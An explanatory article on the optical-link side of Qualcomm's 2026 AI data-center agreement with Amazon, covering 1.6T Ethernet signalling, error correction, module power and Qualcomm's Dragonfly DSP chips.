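# Optical data-center networking in the Amazon–Qualcomm agreement

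## What Amazon and Qualcomm agreed on data-center links

On 8 September 2026, Qualcomm, an American company known for its smartphone chips, announced a collaboration with Amazon on hardware for AI data centers. It covers custom chips for running AI models and the optical links that carry data between machines. Qualcomm is to contribute high-speed signal technology for optical links at up to 1.6 terabits per second (1.6T) and for later generations. Neither company named a specific optical product.

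The hardware is for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business through which Amazon rents out computing power.

### The announcement

The press release (Qualcomm, 2026) has only a few sentences on optics. The two companies are working together on optical links "extending up to 1.6T" and, beyond those, on "future-generation solutions". The work will draw on Qualcomm's SerDes and optical DSP technologies. SerDes circuits merge many slow data streams on a chip into a few fast ones and split them again at the other end. The optical DSP is a signal processor that cleans up the data on its way into and out of a fibre. A summary line at the top of the release puts Qualcomm's products in "high-bandwidth interconnects within Amazon data center networks", but the release gives no further technical detail.

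"Up to 1.6T" is a ceiling, so the agreement also covers slower links, such as 800-gigabit (800G) ones. "Future-generation" has no stated speed. Link speeds have lately doubled at each step, which would make 3.2T next. Qualcomm's *Engineering the next era of purpose-built silicon*, a web page for prospective customers, already lists SerDes circuits of the speed a 3.2T link would need. Reading "future-generation" as 3.2T is still a guess, though an easy one to make.

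It is less clear whether Qualcomm is supplying its own optical products or developing the technology with Amazon. Deutscher (2026), in *Qualcomm inks AI chip, optical networking deal with Amazon*, reported a contract to supply Amazon with AI chips and networking hardware. Constellation Research's *Qualcomm lands AWS deal for custom chips, interconnects* (2026) likewise reports that Qualcomm's existing optical products will go into Amazon's data centers. But StorageReview's *Qualcomm and Amazon Sign Multi-Generation Deal for Custom AI Inference Silicon* describes the two companies as "co-developing" the optical technology. Qualcomm uses "collaborate" in one place and refers to its own products in another, so its wording allows both readings.

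The sentence about SerDes and DSP "technologies" could describe several arrangements. Amazon could buy finished signal processors, have the makers of its optical equipment build them in, or license Qualcomm's circuit designs for its own chips. These arrangements would bring Qualcomm quite different amounts of money.

Neither of the two executives quoted in the release used the word "optical". Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, said that data centers will need "advances in both computing and connectivity" to perform better and more efficiently. Prasad Kalyanaraman, a vice president at AWS, said the joint work on custom chips and "advanced connectivity" was making Amazon's infrastructure faster, more efficient and more cost-effective for customers. In turn, Qualcomm plans to run more of its chip-design software on AWS, including Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models,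 and hopes this will shorten its design cycles.

Qualcomm is new to optics. According to Reuters' *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon* (2026), the company entered the business in 2025 by buying Alphawave for $2.4 billion, and Alphawave's chief executive, Tony Pialis, now runs Qualcomm's data-center chip business. Reuters called the Amazon deal a vote of confidence in that business. Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at TECHnalysis Research, told Reuters that by pairing computing chips with optical links, Qualcomm was showing a range of technologies it could "uniquely" bring to AI infrastructure. The word "uniquely" is generous, since Marvell, another American chipmaker, also sells optical signal processors and, Reuters noted, had struck a custom AI chip deal with Google weeks earlier.

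Most of the coverage gave more prominence to the custom chips, which are for inference, or running a trained model to produce answers. Qualcomm promises several generations of them. It uses "custom silicon" to mean chips engineered around one large customer's workloads, with Qualcomm's own circuit designs and packaging that joins several chips into one unit. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs already designs the Trainium and Inferentia AI accelerators, and Reuters put the annualized revenue of Amazon's custom chip business at over $25 billion at the end of June 2026. StorageReview pointed out that it is still unclear where Qualcomm's chips would fit beside Amazon's own.

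### What the companies left out

The release gives no optical part number or product family and does not describe a finished device. It also does not indicate how many links are involved, how many data centers would get them, or what share of Amazon's purchases in this category would go to Qualcomm. It therefore does not show whether Qualcomm would become a main supplier of optical signal processors to AWS or one of several.

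It also has no delivery dates. Akash Palkhiwala, Qualcomm's finance and operations chief, came closest to giving one at an investor conference the same day. Fierce Network's *Qualcomm pivots toward data centers with Amazon custom-silicon deal* (2026) quotes him as saying "we are already in production with them", with revenue from Amazon to begin in the December quarter. He described an arrangement covering several products over several generations, but did not say which product was in production. His remark could refer to an optical part or a custom AI chip. Qualcomm already had signal processors on the market, and although a custom AI chip takes years to design, that work could have begun long before the announcement.

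Finally, the published totals don't show whether optics make up a tenth of the deal or half of it. Amazon received a warrant to buy Qualcomm shares at a fixed price, which becomes usable in stages, partly as Amazon buys from Qualcomm. The securities filing on the warrant, as summarized in TMTPost's *高通将向亚马逊发行至多2500万股股票的认股权证*, counts server chips, technology, systems and manufacturing services toward a single total, with no separate line for optics. EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported in November that Qualcomm was keeping its target of $5 billion in data-center revenue for fiscal 2027, but that figure covers all of its data-center customers and products.

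### Why AI chips exchange so much data

An AI cluster is many AI chips, in one data center or several, linked so that they can work on a single job. The links are necessary because the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory. A model with a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, takes up a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. If a chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the parameters alone fill five chips, leaving no room for the text the model is working on. Operators often use more chips than the minimum because this can also produce answers faster.

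When a model is split across chips, no chip can finish the calculation alone. In one common arrangement, each chip holds a slice of every layer. At each layer, every chip computes a partial result for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the chips must exchange these results and add them up before the next layer can begin.

Some round numbers, made up for illustration, give a feel for the volume:

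- A partial result is a list of 10,000 numbers at two bytes each, or 20 kilobytes.
- The model has 100 layers with two exchanges per layer, so each chip sends at least 4 megabytes per token.
- The chips serve 1,000 users at once, at 50 tokens per second each, which makes 50,000 tokens per second.

Each chip then sends at least 200 gigabytes (1.6 terabits) per second, enough to fill one of the links in the Amazon agreement.

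Training loads the network differently. Groups of chips process different batches of examples, then average their corrections to the model's parameters, which may number a trillion. In both cases, a slow link leaves the chips idle until the data arrive, unless the software can give them other work in the meantime. StorageReview interprets the optical part of the deal as a way to keep the network from becoming the bottleneck when inference clusters spread over many racks.

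### Copper, fibre and the optical module

Engineers place the chips that exchange the most data close together, and over short distances they prefer copper. The signal leaves the chip as electricity, so a copper cable needs no laser or conversion to light. But copper absorbs more of a signal the faster the signal changes, so each increase in speed shortens the usable distance. At 200 gigabits per second on each pair of wires, a plain copper cable works over little more than a metre, which is enough to connect neighbouring machines in one rack but not machines across a hall. Signal-processing chips in the ends of the cable extend the reach to a few metres but use extra power. Qualcomm sells chips for these active electrical cables and for optical links of up to 20 kilometres, as its *DSPs powering AI and hyperscale data centers* shows.

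Light in a glass fibre loses less than a tenth of its power over a kilometre, and unlike the loss in copper, this loss does not grow with the data rate. Converge Digest's *Lightmatter demos 1.6 Tbps per fiber optical interconnect with Qualcomm SerDes* reports that Lightmatter, a company that builds optical links for AI chips, considers copper's limits in bandwidth, power and reach a major constraint on large AI systems. Lightmatter sells an alternative to copper, but the physics is not in dispute. Engineers disagree about the distance at which fibre becomes worth its price. Fibre needs a converter at each end, and converters cost money, draw power and sometimes fail, so operators tend to use copper wherever it reaches far enough.

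The converter is usually an optical module, also called a transceiver. It is roughly the size of a finger and plugs into a server or a switch, the machine that directs traffic between servers. To send data, the module's signal processor prepares the electrical signal and a modulator imprints it on a laser's light. To receive data, a detector turns the incoming light back into an electrical signal, and the processor recovers the data from it.

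The laser and the modulator turn electrical signals into light, although Deutscher attributes this to the DSP. SerDes and DSPs are both electronics, and Qualcomm's release mentioned neither lasers nor complete modules, so its stated contribution covers the electrical side of an optical link. The fibre has another source. Deutscher reports that in June 2026 Amazon agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware from Corning, a leading maker of fibre-optic cable.

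### What 800G and 1.6T mean

The labels 800G and 1.6T give a link's capacity in each direction, which is 800 gigabits per second for 800G and 1.6 terabits, or 1,600 gigabits, per second for 1.6T. A link splits its data across parallel channels, called lanes, and engineers can reach the same total with fewer fast lanes or more slow ones. Converge Digest's *Marvell expands 1.6T optical DSP portfolio* describes a signal processor that reaches 1.6T with eight lanes of 200 gigabits per second. Another chip in the range converts eight lanes of 100 gigabits into four of 200, so that equipment built for one version of 800G can connect to equipment built for the other.

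Several lanes can share one fibre. Converge Digest reports that 16 lanes did so in the Lightmatter demonstration, each on its own wavelength of light. The demonstration used Qualcomm's SerDes, but nothing connects it to the Amazon agreement.

Network speeds are measured in bits per second and storage in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. An 800G link moves 800 billion bits per second and takes 10 seconds to transfer a terabyte, while a 1.6T link takes 5. Real transfers take somewhat longer because the link also carries addresses and other control information, and it seldom runs at full capacity.

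A terabyte is also the size of the trillion-parameter model above, so these are the times for sending one copy of that model over one link. Averaging the corrections in training moves more data. At two bytes per parameter, sending a full set of corrections takes 20 seconds at 800G and 10 at 1.6T, and training repeats the exchange many thousands of times, so clusters use a great many links at once. An operator who moves from 800G to 1.6T can shorten the waits or carry the same traffic over half as many links, with half as many modules to buy and replace.

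## How a 1.6-terabit optical link works

Data sent from one AI chip to another crosses a short stretch of copper, a length of fibre and another short stretch of copper. The signal fades and blurs along the way, and at 1.6 terabits per second it needs a lot of repair. Qualcomm's stated contribution to the Amazon agreement is the SerDes circuits and optical DSPs that repair it.

### From the chip to a fast lane

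The logic inside an AI chip handles many bits at once, at a relatively low clock speed. If its clock ticks 1.25 billion times a second, it must send 1,280 bits on every tick to fill a 1.6-terabit link. Running that many wires out of the chip for every link would be impractical, so the data leaves through eight lanes, each a pair of wires carrying about 200 gigabits per second. Eight more pairs bring data in.

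For each lane, the SerDes takes in perhaps 160 bits at once and merges them into a single stream. A second SerDes, at the other end of the copper, splits the stream back into parallel bits. No separate clock signal travels with the data, so the receiving circuit must determine from the incoming voltage when each new value begins. The transmitter's clock is also never perfectly even, an irregularity called jitter. If the receiver samples the voltage slightly too early or too late, it reads the signal while it is changing from one value to the next.

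### Two bits per symbol

The simplest way to send bits down a wire is with two voltages, one for 0 and one for 1. A 1.6T link uses four voltages, a scheme called PAM4. A voltage held for one time slot is called a symbol. Each PAM4 symbol carries two bits, so PAM4 needs half as many symbols per second as two-level signalling at the same bit rate.

PAM4 halves the symbol rate because losses in a circuit board climb steeply with frequency. Signal Integrity Journal's *PAM4 for Better and Worse* explains that at high enough frequencies, only tens of millivolts or less reach the receiver, and neighbouring symbols overlap so much that no receiver can separate them. According to the article, PAM4 eases these problems but doesn't solve any of them.

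PAM4 is more vulnerable to noise than two-level signaling. The transmitter's full swing stays the same, so four levels leave three gaps, each a third as high as the original gap. With a swing of 900 millivolts, noise has to shift a two-level signal by 450 millivolts, half the gap, to cause an error, but a shift of 150 millivolts is enough with four levels.

Engineers give such ratios in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. Cutting the gap to a third is a loss of 20 × log₁₀(3), or about 9.5 dB, compared with two-level signalling at the same symbol rate and swing. Intel gives the same figure in a guide to PAM4 and raises it to about 11 dB for circuits whose levels are unevenly spaced.

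The same penalty is smaller in decibels when measured as optical power on the fibre. A 2015 presentation to the IEEE, the engineering association that writes the Ethernet standards, calculated it as 4.678 dB. A photodetector turns optical power into a proportional current, and electrical power grows with the square of the current, so each optical decibel counts as two electrical ones. Reducing the light swing to a third is a loss of about 4.8 dB on the optical scale, and a small difference in error statistics explains why the calculated figure is slightly lower.

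At the same bit rate, PAM4 needs half the symbol rate of two-level signalling and therefore half the bandwidth. This halves the noise, which offsets about 3 dB of PAM4's disadvantage. The reduction in copper loss is larger. A trace that loses 20 dB at the frequencies PAM4 uses could easily lose 35 dB at the doubled frequencies that two-level signalling would need.

The mapping of bits to levels also limits errors. From lowest to highest, the four levels stand for 00, 01, 11 and 10, so neighbouring levels differ in only one bit. If noise pushes a symbol into the next level, only one of its two bits is wrong.

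### The arithmetic of eight lanes

The "200" in a lane of 200 gigabits per second counts only the data that the link delivers. The lane itself runs faster, because the Ethernet logic on the chip adds bits of its own before the SerDes sends anything:

- For every 256 bits, the logic adds one bit that helps the receiver tell data from control information. This raises 200 gigabits per second to 200.78.
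- An error-correcting code known as KP4 then expands every 514 units of data to 544. This raises the rate to 212.5 gigabits per second.
- PAM4 packs two bits into each symbol, so the lane carries 106.25 billion symbols per second.

Eight such lanes carry 1,700 gigabits per second to deliver 1,600, an overhead of 6.25 percent. Each symbol lasts 9.4 trillionths of a second. In that time light travels about two millimetres along a fibre, so a 500-metre fibre holds roughly a quarter of a million symbols per lane at any moment.

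An operator can use a switch port's eight lanes as one connection or split them into several slower ports. For this reason, Kerner's report on the state of the technology, *The race to 1.6T* (2026), distinguishes a switch port with 1.6 terabits of capacity from a 1.6-terabit Ethernet port. A Marvell product brief for one of its DSPs lists the options as one link of 1.6T, two of 800G, four of 400G or eight of 200G. Amazon could therefore fill its data centers with 1.6T modules and run each one as a pair of 800G links.

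### What copper does to the signal

Each lane runs from the chip along a copper trace on the circuit board to the socket that holds the optical module. Losses in the trace round off the signal's sharp steps and smear each symbol into the next. Wherever the trace changes shape, at a connector or where it passes between layers of the board, part of the signal reflects and arrives late. Signals also leak between neighbouring lanes, and every amplifier adds noise.

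The electrical side of Qualcomm's O200 optical DSP tolerates 40 dB of loss between its contacts and those of the other chip, according to the product page. At that limit, power falls by a factor of 10,000 and voltage by a factor of 100, so a one-volt swing arrives as 10 millivolts, which must contain all three gaps between signal levels.

The basic correction is equalization, which boosts the frequencies that the copper weakened. The transmitter can do part of this in advance by exaggerating each change in signal level, and the receiver does the rest. Boosting has a limit because it also amplifies the noise at those frequencies.

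A receiver can also use symbols it has already decoded to correct the next one, a technique called decision feedback. In a simplified example, the four levels are numbered 0 to 3, and half of each symbol spills into the next. If the transmitter sends a 3 and then a 0, the second symbol arrives as 1.5, midway between levels 1 and 2. A receiver that considers each symbol alone would guess 1 or 2, both of which are wrong. A receiver that has already decoded the 3 can subtract its spillover of 1.5 and recover the 0. Decision feedback does not amplify noise, but a wrong decision leads to a wrong subtraction, so one error can cause a run of errors.

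With maximum likelihood sequence detection (MLSD), the receiver waits longer before deciding what each symbol is. It compares a stretch of the signal with what each possible sequence of symbols would have produced, and chooses the best fit. It can do this without trying every combination. If each symbol spills only into the next one, the circuit keeps only four candidate sequences, one for each possible latest symbol, and extends each by four options when a new symbol arrives. That makes 16 comparisons per symbol, or 1.7 trillion per second on one lane. Practical designs take shortcuts, but this amount of computation is why chipmakers advertise low-power MLSD, as Qualcomm does for this chip.

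Once the receiver has identified each symbol, it can send the data on with clean levels and fresh timing, a process called retiming. This removes the jitter and noise from the first stretch of copper, but any misidentified symbols remain in the data as bit errors.

The AI chip or switch and the module's DSP often come from different companies, so both ends of the copper have to follow the same electrical rules. The OIF, an industry forum that writes such rules, has issued two specifications for the 224G speed class, which includes lanes of 212.5 gigabits per second. According to Telecompaper's *OIF issues 224G electrical interconnect specifications under CEI 6.0 standard*, one covers long-reach uses such as backplanes and copper cables, and the other covers medium-reach connections between chips.

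### From electricity to light and back

Data entering the module goes first to the DSP, which removes noise and errors and retimes the signal, according to Marvell's *Ara T Improving AI ROI with DSPs*. The DSP also prepares the signal for the imperfect components that follow.

A driver then amplifies the signal, because modern chips run on less than a volt and a modulator needs more than that to change the light noticeably. The O200's driver output swings by three volts. Older modules often had separate driver chips, while newer designs, including Marvell's and Qualcomm's, put the drivers on the same chip as the DSP.

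The laser shines steadily, and the modulator sets how much of its light enters the fibre. In one common type, an externally modulated laser, a small section next to the laser absorbs more or less light as the voltage changes. Silicon photonics commonly uses interference, with a modulator that splits the light between two paths, delays one slightly and rejoins them so that the two beams reinforce or cancel each other. Brightness does not change linearly with voltage in either type, so evenly spaced voltages would give four unevenly spaced levels of light. The DSP corrects for this by spacing the voltages unevenly so that the light levels are even.

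Over a few hundred metres, dusty or badly aligned connectors can lose more light than the fibre does. Connectors also reflect some light, and light reflected twice travels forward again, slightly delayed, and interferes with the main signal.

Longer fibres add chromatic dispersion. A modulated beam always contains a small spread of wavelengths, which travel at slightly different speeds, so the symbols smear as they travel. Doubling the symbol rate doubles the width of the smear and halves the length of each symbol, which cuts the tolerable distance to about a quarter. According to a presentation published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, dispersion is a significant penalty for 200-gigabit lanes at two kilometres and above.

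At the receiving end, a photodetector turns the light into a current of roughly a milliamp or less, and a transimpedance amplifier turns that current into a usable voltage. The signal is weakest here, so noise from the amplifier degrades it considerably. Marvell's brief shows a module with eight lanes, each with its own laser, photodetector and transimpedance amplifier.

The receiving DSP then equalizes the signal, identifies each symbol, retimes the data and sends it over the second stretch of copper. A SerDes on the destination chip equalizes the signal again and splits it back into slower parallel streams. The chip then corrects the remaining errors.

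The links described so far carry data only in the brightness of the light. Coherent links also use the light's phase and polarization, which requires more complicated optics but lets them reach much farther. In 2025, Alphawave, then awaiting its takeover by Qualcomm, showed a DSP for coherent-lite, a simplified form of coherent transmission for links between nearby buildings, according to Converge Digest's *ECOC25* (2025).

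### Correcting the errors that remain

The receiver still decodes some symbols incorrectly. A 200-gigabit lane would produce far too many errors to be usable without forward error correction (FEC), in which the sender adds check bits that let the receiver find and fix errors without the sender having to resend the data.

KP4, the main code, is a Reed–Solomon code, written RS(544,514). It works on ten-bit units. The sender takes 514 of them, calculates 30 check units and transmits all 544 as a block. The receiver can repair up to 15 damaged units anywhere in the block. It can repair a unit whether one bit is wrong or all ten, so the code copes well with short bursts of errors like those that decision feedback causes.

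The error-correcting code's threshold is a raw error rate of about 2.2 wrong bits in 10,000, according to a 2022 proposal to the IEEE. Other engineers use 2.4. At the lower figure, a block of 5,440 bits contains 1.2 errors on average, and the code can repair up to 15 damaged units per block. But a 1.6T link carries 312.5 million blocks every second, so if errors fall at random, a block with more than 15 damaged units still arrives about once every four hours. If the raw error rate doubles, this happens more than once a second, and if it halves, the average wait is about 17 years. A link can therefore deliver flawless data for months while its signal slowly worsens, then fail after a small further decline.

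Most of this allowance goes to the optical stretch of the link, which is much more prone to errors than the two electrical stretches. A 2022 presentation to the IEEE capped each electrical stretch at one error in 100,000 bits and allowed the optical stretch 24.

As lane speeds rose from 100 to 200 gigabits per second, optical engineers wanted more margin. Another presentation to the IEEE, in 2022, argued that an extra decibel or two would help keep a wide range of optical components usable. Looser requirements allow lasers and modulators from more manufacturers to qualify, which is important to anyone buying modules by the hundred thousand.

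A larger Reed–Solomon code, RS(576,514), with about twice as many check units as KP4, could have provided that margin by raising the threshold to 1.1 errors in 1,000 bits. But switches and other network chips already used KP4, so the engineers kept it as an outer code and added a small inner code for the trip through the fibre. Signal Integrity Journal's *200 Gbps Ethernet Forward Error Correction (FEC) Analysis* reports that the group writing the standard adopted a (128,120) Hamming code, which adds eight check bits to every 120 bits of data.

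If the receiver supplies only zeros and ones, this Hamming code can correct just one wrong bit per block. Soft decisions make the code stronger by also recording how certain each bit was. For example, if the boundary between levels 1 and 2 is 1.5, symbols received at 1.45 and 1.05 both count as level 1, but the first could easily have been a 2. When the check bits reveal an error, the decoder tries flipping the least certain bits first, and can often correct two or more errors in a block.

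| | KP4 alone | KP4 with the inner code |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable raw error rate | 2.2 in 10,000 | 48.5 in 10,000 |
| Coding gain | 7.0 dB | 9.5 dB |
| Symbols per second on the fibre | 106.25 billion | a little over 113 billion |

The error rates and gains are from a 2022 proposal to the IEEE. Coding gain measures how much weaker the signal can be, relative to the noise, for the same final error rate. The extra 2.5 dB of electrical gain corresponds to 1.25 dB of optical gain, so the receiver needs about a quarter less light. The proposal's estimate of the added power is around 100 milliwatts per lane, or 0.8 watts for a 1.6T module.

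Researchers are still looking for better combinations of inner and outer codes. *Performance-Complexity-Latency Trade-offs of Concatenated RS-SDBCH Codes* (2024) studies a family of codes that have a Reed–Solomon outer layer and a soft-decision inner layer, with data-center links as a main use. A stronger code usually needs more circuitry or adds more delay.

Some links omit the inner code to reduce delay. To break up bursts of errors, the sender shuffles bits from different blocks together, and the receiver has to wait for enough of them to undo the shuffle. The added wait matters little on a long link, since light takes about 2.5 microseconds to travel 500 metres of fibre, but it matters more on a 20-metre link, which light crosses in only a tenth of a microsecond. In 2023 a group that included engineers from the optics makers Lumentum and Coherent asked the IEEE for a mode without the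 inner code on links of 500 metres and two kilometres, mainly to reduce latency. The presentation published by the ITU places the inner code inside the module to counter dispersion at two and ten kilometres, and lists a 500-metre variant that omits it.

At least one product on sale reflects the same division. Lumentum's product page, *1.6T 2×DR4 TRO OSFP Transceiver Module*, lists the optical lanes of this 500-metre module at 212.5 gigabits per second. With the inner code, they would run at about 227 gigabits per second.

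### The standard behind the link

These rules belong to IEEE 802.3dj, a nearly finished extension of the Ethernet standard for lanes of 200 gigabits per second and links of up to 1.6T. The IEEE approves a standard by repeated ballots, and after each one the drafting group works through the voters' comments and issues a new draft. In the ballot that closed on 15 August 2026, 117 voters were in favour and 18 against, according to results the group's chair sent to its mailing list (D'Ambrosia, 2026). The 86 percent approval exceeded the required 75 percent, but voters also submitted 185 comments.

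The group met in September to resolve them. It aimed to produce draft 3.3, hold another ballot and obtain conditional permission to send the result to RevCom, the committee that reviews finished standards (D'Ambrosia, 2026, *Agenda and General Information*). An earlier IEEE notice named RevCom's December 2026 meeting as the target. The group also asked to extend the project's deadline as a precaution.

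Judging by their titles, the optical presentations at the September session, listed by the IEEE (2026), were mostly about measurement: how to grade a transmitter, how to calibrate the deliberately poor signal used to test a receiver, and how to count errors across all lanes. None of the titles proposes a new line rate or a different code. Chipmakers can therefore build to the draft with little risk that the basic design will change, though a module that passes one company's tests could still fail another's until everyone measures the same way. Kerner wrote in September that more than a dozen vendors were about to connect their 1.6T switches, modules and cables at a trade show in Spain to test whether they worked together.

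The standard's chief editor, Matt Brown, works for Qualcomm, as his report on the draft shows (Brown (2026), in *Chief Editor's Report*). The editor does not decide what goes into the standard, and editors from Cisco, Broadcom, Nvidia and Huawei also work on it, but Qualcomm's engineers know its details as well as any other company's engineers do.

### Power and energy per bit

A 1.6T module draws between about 16 and 28 watts. The American chipmaker Broadcom said modules with an earlier DSP draw 28 watts and those with its successor draw less than 23, according to Fierce Electronics' *Broadcom lowers optical transceiver power draw AI clusters*. A Broadcom manager told Fierce Electronics that the company's partners wanted to get down toward 20 watts. Marvell's *Dropping Optical Power for AI* describes a 24-watt module with Marvell's DSP and Coherent's optics. Lumentum's 500-metre module typically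 draws 16 watts because its DSP handles only outgoing data.

Dividing the power by the data rate gives the energy per bit. At 24 watts, a module moving 1.6 trillion bits per second in each direction uses 15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for every bit it sends. A link has two modules and carries data both ways, so the whole link also uses 15 picojoules per bit delivered.

| 1.6T module | Watts | Picojoules per bit | 100,000 modules |
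|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, earlier DSP | 28 | 17.5 | 2.8 megawatts |
| Marvell DSP, Coherent optics | 24 | 15 | 2.4 megawatts |
| Broadcom, newer DSP | under 23 | under 14.4 | under 2.3 megawatts |
| Target of Broadcom's partners | 20 | 12.5 | 2.0 megawatts |
| Lumentum, DSP for outgoing data only | 16 | 10 | 1.6 megawatts |

The figures all come from the parts' vendors, and some are typical values while others are upper limits, so small differences between the rows mean little. They also assume a fully loaded link. The laser and the DSP keep running even when there is no data to send, so at half load the energy per useful bit roughly doubles.

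A single transfer uses little energy. Sending a terabyte, the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, takes 120 joules at 15 picojoules per bit, as much as a 10-watt lamp uses in 12 seconds. But modules run all year, and large clusters have many of them. The table uses a round figure of 100,000 modules, enough for 50,000 links. At 24 watts each, they draw 2.4 megawatts and use about 21 gigawatt-hours a year, not counting cooling. If an AI chip takes a kilowatt, the same power would run 2,400 chips, and cutting one watt from every module would free enough for another 100. Broadcom's manager made this argument for cutting power, saying that power used by the optics is unavailable for computing.

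Published figures rarely give the DSP's power use separately, but it can be estimated by comparing modules with and without one. Gazettabyte's *Adtran breaks the 1W barrier with 800G linear pluggable optics* puts early 800G modules without a DSP at 5 to 8 watts. Broadcom's figure for recent 800G modules with a DSP is just under 13 watts. The difference is 5 to 8 watts, or roughly 40 to 60 percent of the total. The same share of a 24-watt module would be 9 to 15 watts. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about half", because the modules differ in other ways and leaving out the DSP shifts some of its work to the chip at the other end of the copper.

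The inner code's estimated 0.8 watts is a small part of that. Most of the DSP's power presumably goes into sampling and equalizing the signal billions of times a second, on both the electrical and optical sides. Marvell told Electronic Design that moving its DSP to a finer, 3-nanometre process and putting the laser drivers on the same chip cut a whole module's power by more than 20 percent compared with its previous generation.

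### When a link fails

Links often fail gradually. As a laser ages or dust settles in a connector, the raw error rate rises, but for a while the receiver corrects every error. It also counts the corrections, so software can raise an alarm when blocks begin to need many of them, and a technician can clean the connector or swap the module before any data is lost.

If nobody does, some blocks become impossible to repair. The network then drops the affected data, and the sender has to transmit it again. In ordinary internet traffic, no one would notice a delay of a fraction of a millisecond. But in an AI job, the chips must combine their partial results before starting the next step, so thousands of chips may sit idle until one late piece arrives. A single poor link can therefore slow a whole cluster, and it is harder to find than a dead one.

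The effect of a dead link depends on where it is. Switches usually have several routes between them, so traffic moves to the remaining links and the job continues, perhaps a little slower. An AI chip may have only one route to its first switch. If that link fails, the other chips in a training run wait for the missing data until the software times out and stops the job. The operator then replaces or bypasses the failed part and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training.

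The lost computing time adds up quickly. If a job uses 10,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every hour, a failure destroys half an hour of work on average. If detection and restarting take another 15 minutes, each failure wastes 7,500 chip-hours. If one module in a hundred fails each year, a network with 100,000 modules has 1,000 failures a year, or nearly three a day. Most would affect smaller jobs or occur where the network can route around them, but at this scale reliability can easily matter more to an operator than a watt or two of power.

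Qualcomm is designing Amazon's custom chips for inference, where a failed link does less damage than in training. An operator normally runs many copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. If a link inside one group fails, that group stops and loses the answers it was producing, but the software can send the same requests to another copy. Users wait a little longer, and the operator has less capacity until the group is running again.

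## Which Qualcomm chips fit the agreement

Qualcomm sells five signal processors for data-center links, three for fibre and two for copper. The O200, an optical DSP for links of up to 1.6T, most closely matches the wording of the Amazon announcement. This match is an inference, because neither company has named a part. Qualcomm could also be supplying circuit designs or a chip it doesn't list publicly.

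### Alphawave's move from designs to chips

Qualcomm acquired the technology with Alphawave Semi, which Tony Pialis and others founded in 2017 to license circuit designs, mainly for SerDes. A fast SerDes is hard to design and needs reworking for every new manufacturing process, so many chipmakers pay to use a proven design in their own chips. The designer collects a licence fee, usually charges for engineering help, and may get a royalty on each chip sold.

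Finished chips can bring in far more money, but the seller has to pay for manufacturing and find customers who buy in volume. Alphawave acquired OpenFive, a designer of custom chips, in 2022. It moved into shipping chips in 2023, according to Flaherty's *Alphawave launches Connectivity business with 3nm DSP chiplets*.

The change was far from complete a year later. In 2024 licences and engineering fees brought in $258.8 million of the company's $307.6 million in revenue, according to annual results from Alphawave Semi (2025). Their share rose from 52 percent in 2023 to 84 percent because Alphawave was dropping OpenFive's older, low-margin chips before it had many new ones to sell. Its connectivity unit made its first chip sales in the last quarter of 2024, for optical links in large cloud data centers, according to a trading update from Alphawave Semi (2025).

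In March 2025 Alphawave introduced three families of DSPs. Cu-Wave chips were for copper cables of up to three metres, O-Wave chips for fibre links of up to two kilometres, and Co-Wave chips for fibre links of up to 20 kilometres. Customers could get early units of all three to test. Alphawave said that it had been working with "a leading North American hyperscaler" (a company that runs cloud data centers on a very large scale) and hoped to deploy the products within 12 months. That description fits Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta equally well.

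Later that year, Qualcomm agreed to buy Alphawave at an enterprise value of about $2.4 billion, which includes net debt as well as the value of the shares. That was nearly eight times Alphawave's 2024 revenue, and Alphawave had lost $42.5 million that year. Qualcomm wanted to bring its existing Oryon CPU and Hexagon AI processor designs into data centers, and described Alphawave's wired connections as the complement to them. It completed the purchase in December 2025, about a quarter ahead of schedule.

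### The five Dragonfly chips

Qualcomm now sells the DSPs under the Dragonfly brand, which also covers its data-center CPUs and AI accelerators. The letters O, CO and CU in their names match Alphawave's O-Wave, Co-Wave and Cu-Wave, and Qualcomm's web page for the range repeats whole phrases from Alphawave Semi's *PAM4 and Coherent-lite DSPs Powering AI & Hyperscale Data Centers*. The chips may have changed a little. For instance, Flaherty described the 2025 products as 3-nanometre parts, but Qualcomm lists the CO400 as 5-nanometre.

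The specifications below are from the individual product pages, among them Qualcomm's *O100*, Qualcomm's *CO400* and Qualcomm's *CU200*.

| Chip | Top speed | Per lane or wavelength | Process | Modulation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O100 | 800G | 100G | 4 nm | PAM4 | Optical modules |
| O200 | 1.6T | 200G | 3 nm | PAM4 | Optical modules |
| CO400 | 800G | 400G | 5 nm | 16-QAM on two polarizations | Optical modules for up to 20 km |
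| CU100 | 800G | 100G | 4 nm | PAM4 | Active electrical cables, circuit boards |
| CU200 | 1.6T | 200G | 3 nm | PAM4 | Active electrical cables, circuit boards |

The number in each name is the data rate of one lane or wavelength, so the CO400 has the highest number but only half the O200's total speed. A process name such as "3 nm" identifies a generation of manufacturing and no longer measures any part of the chip. A newer process usually lets the same circuit run on less power.

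The two CU chips do for copper roughly what the O chips do for fibre. They can be used in active electrical cables or on a circuit board, partway along a trace that is too long for the signal to cross unaided. The CU200 tolerates 45 dB of loss, 5 dB more than the electrical side of the O200, so it can recover a signal with about a third as much power.

### Inside the O200

The O200 handles eight lanes of 200 gigabits per second in each direction, and Qualcomm offers it for both 1.6T and 800G modules.

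The chip's built-in driver works with both externally modulated lasers and silicon-photonic modulators, so a module maker can design a module around each and keep shipping if either runs short.

Qualcomm lists sequence detection (MLSD) for the O200 and the CU200 but not for their 100-gigabit counterparts. MLSD picks the best-fitting series of symbols instead of judging each one alone. It is more useful in the faster chips because doubling the symbol rate makes symbols blur into each other more, and a simpler receiver would misread more of them. Qualcomm calls its version "low power" but publishes no wattage for the detector or the chip, so outsiders can't tell whether a module with an O200 would use more or less power than the 23- and 24-watt modules built on rival DSPs.

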